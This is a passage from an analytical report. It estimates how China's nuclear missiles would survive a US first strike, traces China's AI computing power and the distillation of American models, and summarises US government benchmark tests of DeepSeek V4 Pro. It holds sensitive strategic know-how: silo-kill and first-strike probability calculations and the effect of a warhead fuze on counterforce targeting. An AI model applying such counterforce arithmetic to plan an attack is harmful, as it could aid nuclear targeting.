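| Dispersed; attacker destroys 20% and has no missile defense | 20.4 | 16.3 | over 99% |

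Moving the trucks out of their garrisons matters more than anything else in the table. Missile defense matters most when few missiles survive. In the first row, the chance that at least one warhead arrives would rise from 30 to about 52 percent if none were intercepted.

Hiding missiles adds to the attacker's risk even when it probably fails. If there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker has overlooked one garrison with six missiles, the chance in the first row that at least one warhead arrives rises from 30 to 37 percent.

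### The American calculation

In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States could achieve "damage limitation" against the same force, which means destroying or intercepting enough Chinese weapons to make an all-out nuclear war meaningfully less destructive. They counted about 45 Chinese missiles that could reach American cities, 20 in silos and 25 on trucks.

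They thought American intelligence had very probably located every operational silo. If so, there was a 55 to 95 percent chance that no Chinese silo-based missile would survive, and at least a 90 percent chance that no more than one would. The attack would take 10 submarine-launched Trident missiles or 40 land-based Minuteman missiles. If the United States could detect which of its missiles had failed and quickly launch replacements, the chance that no Chinese silo-based missile survived would be at least 90 percent.

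They also rated China's submarines as highly vulnerable. The Jin-class submarines were reportedly about as noisy as Soviet ones from the 1970s, and would have to sail for almost two weeks before their missiles could reach the continental United States.

The truck-mounted launchers were harder to destroy. Glaser and Fetter estimated that 25 warheads might be enough to destroy all 25 launchers if they were parked and the United States knew where they were. If the launchers were driving along known roads, destroying them might take 100 to 300 warheads. But the United States would first have to find them. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties against Iraq's 30 or so mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill.

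Wu does not think the Scud hunt proves that Chinese launchers would be safe, and neither do Glaser and Fetter. The United States had not studied Iraqi hiding places before the war, but it has watched China's missile force for years. The DF-31A, China's main truck-mounted ICBM at the time, weighs ten times as much as a Scud and travels with a conspicuous convoy. A nuclear warhead can also destroy a launcher without a direct hit.

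A fleet of radar satellites able to track China's truck-mounted missile launchers would cost at least $100 billion, and China could counter it with decoys, tunnels and mountain routes. Glaser and Fetter thought China would find it harder to defeat large numbers of small, cheap camera satellites, although these cannot take pictures at night or through clouds. It is also uncertain whether AI could pick out the launchers in so many images.

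Glaser and Fetter concluded that the trucks would probably survive if China dispersed them with their warheads early in a crisis, hid them well, and could launch from places the United States had not identified. The two Americans had more confidence in China's missiles than Wu did, mainly because the two analyses consider attacks at different times. Wu defines assured retaliation by the worst case, a surprise attack on an ordinary day, and Glaser and Fetter agreed that missiles in their garrisons would be vulnerable.

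Wu wrote in 2013 that Chinese missiles could be launched only from sites surveyed in advance. An attacker who found those sites could destroy them and leave the missiles useless. Glaser and Fetter, however, thought it highly likely that satellite navigation had removed the need to survey sites in advance.

Even if many missiles survived a first strike, an attack on China's leaders and communications could prevent crews from receiving orders to launch them. China could reduce this danger by authorizing local commanders in advance to fire, or by launching on warning, but both would weaken the central control that Wu says its leaders value most.

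Glaser and Fetter recommended that the United States stop trying to preserve a damage-limiting capability. They judged that American and allied conventional forces could deter a large Chinese attack in East Asia without that capability, and that pursuing it would give both sides reasons to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Wu later judged in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022) that a conventional war was extremely unlikely to turn nuclear by accident, provided both sides showed restraint.

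### A new fuze for submarine warheads

The United States was meanwhile making its submarine warheads better at destroying silos. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) argued that a new fuze had increased the killing power of American ballistic missiles "by a factor of roughly three". American officials had presented the modernization program as a way to keep the warheads safe and reliable.

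A fuze determines when a warhead explodes. An older fuze detonates the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far explodes beyond its target. Late in the flight, the new fuze compares the warhead's altitude with the planned altitude, uses the difference to estimate how far the warhead will overshoot, and detonates it earlier, as it passes over the target.

Suppose a warhead is descending at an angle of 30 degrees and will land 150 meters beyond a silo that only an explosion within 100 meters would destroy. If the warhead explodes on the ground, the silo survives. But its path passes within 75 meters of the silo (150 × sin 30°), and an explosion at that point would destroy the silo. The fuze cannot correct for a warhead that falls short or drifts sideways, but an attacker can aim slightly long so that more of the errors are ones the fuze can correct.

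Tripling killing power less than triples the chance of destroying a target. If one old warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, three independent ones have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³). A fuze that raises one warhead's chance to 87.5 percent therefore makes it as effective against that silo as three old ones. According to Kristensen and colleagues, all American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets by 2017, up from about 20 percent a decade earlier.

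The fuze mattered little against the 20 or so Chinese silos that Glaser and Fetter studied, since a handful of submarine missiles could already destroy them. It would matter much more against hundreds. With two warheads aimed at each of 320 silos, about 80 silos would survive if each warhead had a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and only 5 if the chance were 87.5 percent. If 15 percent of the warheads were duds, about 106 and 21 silos would survive, respectively. The fuze cannot make up for duds or help find truck-mounted missiles.

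Kristensen and colleagues could not foresee a competent and properly informed American president ordering a surprise strike on Russia or China, but they worried about how other countries would plan. In *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, Kristensen expected those countries to see American submarines less as a means of retaliation and more as a first-strike weapon. He and his colleagues also thought that Russia and China might see American missile defenses, despite their severe limitations, as a way to intercept the few missiles left after such a strike.

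CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a review of publications mostly from 2017 to 2022, found that many Chinese authors worried that new military technology was undermining China's small deterrent. In 2020 Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese colonel, said that two decades of changes had made China able to strike back after a first strike. ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* reports that he also cited unnamed American assessments that only one Chinese warhead would survive and reach the United States.

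### From silos to warheads

In mid-2021, outside analysts using commercial satellite images found that China was building three large fields of missile silos. *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) places them in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. The fields have about 320 silos in total, many times the number China had before. Analysts recognized the sites partly because the domes over the excavations looked like those at a known missile training area. American analysts had identified Soviet launch complexes in a similar way in 1961.

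The 2021 photographs showed roughly how many silos there were, but not how many would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. They were consistent with 100 silos holding missiles with one warhead each, which would require 100 warheads, and with all 320 holding missiles with three warheads each, which would require 960.

Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, suggested that China might be playing a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to strike every silo. In the late 1970s, the United States had considered hiding 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. Glaser and Fetter cite reports that China had already built decoy silos for its older missiles.

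Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 320 silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The attack takes 640 warheads, however many of the silos are empty. That is more than a third of the roughly 1,670 strategic warheads the United States has deployed.

| Silos with a missile | Missiles expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 29% |
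| 100 | 4 | 2% |
| 320 | 13 | close to zero |

Empty silos thus use up the attacker's warheads but add little to the number of missiles that survive. A country that wanted to be sure it could retaliate would have a reason to put missiles in them.

In its annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three silo fields. This largely ruled out the possibility that China was hiding only a few dozen missiles among the silos, but left open whether the remaining silos, up to two-thirds of the total, held missiles. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, close to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' estimate of 620 warheads for 2026. It still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

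The 100 loaded silos could be consistent with that tally's figure of only 34 deployed warheads if China still keeps most of its warheads in storage, since missiles in the silos could then be unarmed.

The number of launchers is also a poor guide to the number of warheads elsewhere in the Chinese force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) lists 250 launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, but assigns them only 100 nuclear warheads. It assigns 60 warheads to 12 launchers for the DF-5B, a missile that can carry up to five.

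Analysts can check such counts against the supply of nuclear material. In 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published a claim that China might have around 3,000 warheads, based largely on its network of military tunnels. Acton (2011) called the story tempting to dismiss, and Wu gave a reason to dismiss it. He assumed that a warhead needs 4 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so 3,000 warheads would have needed 12 tons of plutonium. He used estimates that China had 1.8 tons of plutonium, enough for 450 warheads, and 16 tons of uranium, enough for 640. Assuming half the material was held in reserve, he estimated that China had 200 to 300 warheads.

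This method can also go wrong. Wu's figures imply that China would run out of plutonium at 450 warheads, well below current estimates of its arsenal. Either China had more plutonium than he thought, its warheads use less, or it has made more. The Union of Concerned Scientists noted that the old production plants appeared idle but well maintained, and that China could divert plutonium from its civilian reactors.

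Forecasts depend even more on assumptions. CNAS (2022) started from 350 warheads in 2021 and projected between 620 and 1,250 for 2030. It found that the starting number mattered less than China's strategy and ambitions. The 2026 tally has already reached the bottom of the 2030 range.

Schneider (2024) argues that the Pentagon and the Federation of American Scientists may both be greatly undercounting China's nuclear weapons. If so, he writes, China could have several thousand weapons, and superiority over the United States, within a few years. Chinese secrecy makes this hard to disprove, but the slower growth the Pentagon reported for 2024 is evidence against it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) forecast more narrowly that China could match the United States in land-based strategic missiles by 2030. With more than 300 new silos, China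 could do that and still have far fewer warheads than the United States.

Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* calculates that if China expanded its arsenal from 350 to 1,000 warheads, the American lead would fall from about 11:1 to about 4:1. But it calls these ratios deceptive because deterrence needs only a few deliverable weapons. That is close to Wu's view, and it makes the buildup harder to explain. If uncertain retaliation was enough, China had little need for 320 new silos that are visible to satellites.

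The silos fit two of Wu's four routes to assured retaliation, a larger arsenal and missiles ready to launch on warning. In 2013 he argued that uncertainty guided China's nuclear buildup and that its posture had not changed substantially. That argument has seemed out of date since 2021. His 2019 prediction that the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level has held up better.

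### What each side has to believe

In the first row of the table of 45 missiles, the defender has a 30 percent chance of landing at least one warhead. A defender who demands assured retaliation would call that a failure, but an attacker would have to accept almost a one in three chance of losing a city. The defender can therefore believe its force is inadequate while the attacker believes a strike is too dangerous, without either misreading the odds. Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, made a similar point about NATO, saying that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent.

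By the same reasoning, damage limitation can succeed without making an attack attractive. Glaser and Fetter's range for meaningful damage limitation starts at ten warheads on ten cities. In the second row about four warheads arrive, so the attack would count as a success by that measure. But they also write that American leaders would take very few actions, if any, that they expected to lead to the loss of even one city.

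A leader who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike first. If the defender in the example fired all 45 missiles first, about 18 warheads would arrive. Striking the missile trucks in their garrisons would reduce the expected number to 0.4, so a leader who cared only about how many warheads arrived would strike first once the chance of being attacked passed 2 percent. If the trucks had already dispersed, about four warheads would arrive after a first strike, and the chance would have to pass 23 percent. Dispersing the missiles early therefore makes a first strike much less tempting, although Glaser and Fetter, like Lieber and Press, warn that it could also escalate the crisis.

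## How much computing power China has, 2025 to 2026

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an AI model that came close to the leading American ones on many tests, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. American companies were then spending tens of millions of dollars to train a model, according to 80,000 Hours. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through a problem before answering, and many people concluded that China had caught up. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

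As in 1957, people saw one success and inferred a capacity they could not see. DeepSeek had published the cost of a training run, which did not establish how many chips the company or China had. Analysts have been trying to determine both numbers ever since.

### The $5.576 million training run

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3 in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips.

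| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on answering and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would need about 57 days for this training run. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and at $3 the same run would cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek stated that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which developers change one part of a design at a time to measure its effect. The total also excludes salaries and chip purchases, and it is not the cost of R1, the model that caused the alarm.

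The number of GPU-hours reported for V3 is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in the reported GPU-hours, each H800 would have had to run at roughly a sixth of its top rated speed, which is easily achievable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a more detailed formula and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours. V3's weights are public, so anyone can check its size, but the amount of training text is DeepSeek's own figure. These checks show that DeepSeek's account is consistent, but they don't prove that it is true.

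Other developers have reported similar costs. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained a smaller model on 1,024 H100s in about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Its researchers write in *Olmo 3* (2025) that they prefer to report elapsed time because a single dollar figure poorly reflects the resources involved. Even the 56 days were mostly spent applying a recipe they had already worked out.

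Developing a training method usually costs more than the final run. Suppose a company makes 20 experimental runs, each a tenth the size of V3's, and employs 150 engineers for a year at $300,000 each. The experiments cost about $11 million and the engineers $45 million. With the final run, the total is about $62 million, 11 times the headline figure, even if the company rents every chip. A competitor that copied the finished method might pay for little more than the final run.

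DeepSeek also owned its chips. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips and had spent well over $500 million on them. The estimate drew on industry sources that outsiders cannot check. If it was right, the V3 run used about 4 percent of the chips, so both figures could be true.

American laboratories questioned the significance of the low cost more than the figure itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual decline in prices. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, a practice called distillation.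 Both companies compete with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls. But Am I Stronger Yet?'s *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a commentary written at the time, also judged that R1 was mostly less capable than OpenAI's o1, the model it most resembled.

In April 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing power. The prediction about models was wrong. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Chinese models never came within four months of the American frontier. Epoch AI has also made many of the estimates of China's computing power.

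### Counting chips

Chinese companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵, so 100,000 of the Huawei chips count as about 50,000 H100s.

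The conversion probably overstates how useful Chinese chips are for training, because it ignores their memory capacity and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, add that weaker software makes Chinese chips less useful than their specifications suggest. Some Chinese companies say they have overcome this. The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test this and several other hardware claims.

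Analysts estimate domestic chip production from the scarcest input. For Huawei, China's leading chip designer, this is high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory an AI chip needs beside its processor. Wu used plutonium in the same way to limit estimates of China's warheads. This method is safer than projecting from factory capacity, as American analysts did with Soviet missiles, because the scarcest input limits how much Huawei can make, whatever it intends.

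Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces around 200 times as much computing power in total. For 2028, it estimates that Nvidia has 11 times the memory and gets 9 times the computing power per gigabyte, for a total about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

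China's chip production is a poor measure of its computing power because so many of its chips are foreign. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. Some of this trade is legal. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, although Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it. In 2026 Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Nvidia usually sells such cards for games and design work.

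### A data center seen from above

Satellite images can't show individual chips, but they can show the cooling equipment on the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such images to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026. It excludes one of the site's three zones because that zone lacked the cooling that AI chips require. It treats a building as operating if it was structurally complete and its cooling tower fans left colored streaks in the images, a sign that the blades were turning. In one case, it also cites cars parked out front.

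They then estimated the site's power supply from its cooling equipment and inferred the number and type of chips from company statements and from what Huawei could supply at the time. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026, drawing 170 megawatts and costing about $6.4 billion.

Epoch's forecast for early 2028 includes 37,000 H100-equivalents from a building still under construction. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators. Epoch assumes that they will be Ascend 950DTs and that 76 percent of the racks will be filled, the occupancy reported for the surrounding area. That gives 76,000 chips, each with about half the computing power of an H100, or 38,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to Epoch's figure.

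Epoch gives the site's capacity as a single number, but it applied the 76 percent to the existing buildings too. The August 2026 figure falls to 64,000 if 60 percent of the racks are full and rises to 96,000 if 90 percent are. Photographs of the roof can't show how many racks are full, just as photographs of the silo fields in western China can't show how many silos hold missiles.

### National totals

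Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. They give single figures, not ranges. If China's true share were 8 percent, the United States would have nine times as much as China, and if it were 15 percent, about five times as much.

Earlier estimates fall in that range. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an Epoch figure of about 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, and a RAND estimate of up to a tenfold U.S. advantage in high-performance clusters. Tao also gives China's own count for June 2025, 788 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second, which on paper equals about 800,000 H100s.

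Other estimates give much larger ratios. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, according to an article on ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much computing power as China. The ratios differ largely because they compare different things.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
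|---|---|---|
| Tao, citing Epoch | Shares of world AI computing power | about 5 times |
| Bogaart and colleagues | Computing power delivered to each country since 2022 | about 7 times |
| Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | Computing power available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | about 16 times |
| 80,000 Hours | Production of AI computing power | about 50 times |
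| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | about 200 times |

A ratio of production describes what China would have if it could get no foreign chips, so it does not measure what Chinese laboratories can train now. The ratio of delivered chips covers whole countries, including chips used for advertising, research and ordinary business. The Institute for Progress figure comes closest to comparing model developers, but it requires a further estimate of who uses which chips.

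These figures go out of date quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, more than half of the capacity ever installed is less than a year old, and a country that lost access to new chips for a year would lose about half its share.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Customs records can help detect smuggling because two governments record the same trade. In the 15 months to June 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of goods leaving for China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The declared prices, $80,000 to $150,000 per server, fit AI equipment. The importers had little reason to mislead Chinese customs, since the trade broke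 American rules rather than Chinese ones.

Stewart cautions that this does not prove diversion. Such records often disagree for innocent reasons. If a Malaysian server reaches China through Hong Kong, for example, China may record Malaysia as its origin while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The number of chips is also uncertain. At an assumed $30,000 to $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $3.2 billion buys 64,000 to 107,000 chips. If they were all H100s, they would have about as much computing power as the Huawei site had in August 2026.

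Trade data provide better evidence. Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. A likely explanation is that the earlier imports included smuggled chips, although a permit requirement can also discourage some lawful trade.

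Chinese companies can use foreign chips without importing them by renting them in other countries, and 80,000 Hours considers this their biggest foreign source of computing power. American rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but did not stop them from using those chips in data centers abroad. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home.

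A count by location includes those servers in Malaysia's total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers have a reasonable idea of how much computing power China makes and imports, but cloud companies do not publish how much Chinese customers rent. In Epoch's count, about 18 percent of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China. If Chinese companies rented a quarter of that, China's share would rise from 10 to 14.5 percent, and the American advantage would shrink from sevenfold to fivefold. It would shrink further if they also rented chips inside the United States.

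Renting computing power requires money as well as access. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn roughly a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to research that Stewart summarizes. Chan testified to Congress that limited capital and export controls both constrain Chinese laboratories.

Renting chips has since become harder for Chinese developers. By November 2026 the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware relays reports that data centers in the region had spare capacity and that Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, had delayed releases for lack of chips. Both reports suggest that rented chips had been important to Chinese developers, but neither gives a number.

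### From a compute ratio to months

Analysts convert a ratio of computing power into a time lead by asking how long ago the leader had as much computing power as the follower has now. They usually measure "effective compute", the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a laboratory uses five times as many operations each year and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

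Let *R* be the leader's advantage and *g* the yearly growth factor. If the two sides' methods are equally efficient, the lead in months is

12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

A 16-fold advantage in computing power and 15-fold annual growth imply a lag of 12.3 months. The Institute for Progress estimated about 13 months for the same advantage, which implies growth of about 13-fold a year. The observed lag is about 6.5 months.

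| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from a 5-fold advantage | Lead from a 7-fold advantage | Lead from a 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 12 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 15-fold | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The faster growth is, the shorter the lead in time that a given ratio represents, because the leader had the follower's resources more recently. The growth rate is disputed. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the computing needed to match an existing level of performance falls about 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result depends on including a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient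 methods. Any later model would look efficient beside them.

Published estimates of the lead that a computing advantage gives differ just as widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* pairs a fivefold advantage with a lead of only three to six months. By the formula, the two-year lead implies growth of about threefold a year and the three-month lead implies more than 600-fold, so the estimates must rest on different assumptions about how fast a follower can copy.

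The 16-fold ratio may also overstate the American advantage in developing models, because laboratories also use their chips to serve customers, and American companies have many more of them. If American laboratories devote 40 percent of their computing power to development and Chinese ones 60 percent, the advantage in development falls to about 11-fold, a lead of 10 or 11 months at 15-fold growth.

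### How much distillation explains

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months, the difference between the 13 months it expected and the lag that analysts observe. At the institute's implied growth rate, 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold increase in computing power, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, puts the lag at three to six months and cites a proportionally similar estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who said the lag could almost double without distillation.

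If this were only a subtraction, it would be of little use, because the result depends so heavily on the assumptions. A 16-fold advantage leaves about eight months unexplained with tenfold growth, but less than two with 60-fold growth. A fivefold advantage with 15-fold growth predicts a lag of seven months, which leaves nothing unexplained. The observed lag is also uncertain, because it is usually measured between public releases and American companies often hold back their best models for months. The ChinaTalk article adds two months for this, which by itself would reduce the unexplained part from 6.5 months to about four.

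The institute checked its figure against direct evidence, including experiments by DeepSeek. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Distillation clearly works when the teacher model is far stronger than the student and the answers are easy to check, as they are in mathematics. A large Chinese model has less to gain from a slightly better American one, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

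There is good evidence that Chinese companies collect the outputs of American models in bulk, though most of that evidence comes from the American companies. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* summarizes Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages to five companies in five months. That is more than 200 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although many of the messages may have been useless for training. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, independently found that the practice had spread from research into industry, mainly to train smaller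 models.

These counts measure how much Chinese companies took, but the value of what they took is harder to estimate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as routine processing of existing data and says the reported campaigns likely had very mixed effects. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for a later stage, in which it attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. On this view, the later stage produces the large gains, and Chinese companies distill because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write the preparatory data, which they could do if they had to.

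A follower has other ways to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* distinguishes using a rival's outputs from copying its ideas and from inventing better methods. Copying ideas can be quick even without access to the original. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models soon after OpenAI's o1. The ChinaTalk article adds that Chinese laboratories can buy training data and practice tasks cheaply once American ones have paid to develop them. It calls all these benefits "drafting", as when a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that other factors mattered at least as much as distillation.

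The steadiness of the lag does not show which of these explanations is right. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a consistent lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. But the formula above gives a constant lag whenever the compute ratio and the growth rate stay the same, even without copying. A steady delay in copying ideas would also produce a constant lag.

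Some Chinese replies have been more specific than the general denials that Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model might contain text written by other AI systems. The denial covers only one model and one kind of data, and it came before Anthropic's accusations. In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. A memo from Fudan University (2026) noted that Anthropic had used its accusations to argue for export controls on chips.

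ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, ordered the company's AI laboratory to stop distilling any models but its own, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report attributed this to fear of the White House. A Chinese outlet said the reason was that Zhang thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but was very unlikely to let ByteDance overtake it.

American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If distillation shortens the lag by six months, the lag should grow as Chinese companies release models trained after the change. But the US government restricted rented chips at about the same time, so either change could cause a longer lag. Comparing ByteDance with Chinese rivals that kept distilling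 would partly separate the two causes, provided the analyst also allowed for ByteDance's greater wealth and larger supply of chips.

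## The US government's tests of Chinese models, 2026

Saying that China is six months behind requires deciding which older American model the best Chinese model now equals. The US government makes such comparisons through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest open-weight model, and on May 1 it reported that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

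On the tests DeepSeek chose and ran, V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. Both sides tested the same model, so the six-month difference in the implied lag must come from the choice of tests and how each side ran them.

### Nine tests in five fields

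CAISI tested cybersecurity skills with CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model typically has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It used two tests of software engineering. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model has to fix real faults reported in popular open-source projects, and in PortBench, which CAISI wrote, it has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language.

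The science tests were FrontierScience, OpenAI's set of olympiad and research-level problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning. The other three cover advanced high school competition mathematics.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
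| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
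| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI gave the five fields equal weight and divided each field's weight equally among its tests. Of these nine tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the overall score, as do the three mathematics tests combined. The shares are approximate because CAISI calculated the overall scores from 16 tests and 35 models, including older ones.

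An AI agent, a model that uses tools and reads the results, can often do better if allowed to work longer. CAISI therefore gave every model the same budget on a given benchmark, 1 million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each input token counts at 25 percent the first time the model reads it and 2 percent each time after that.

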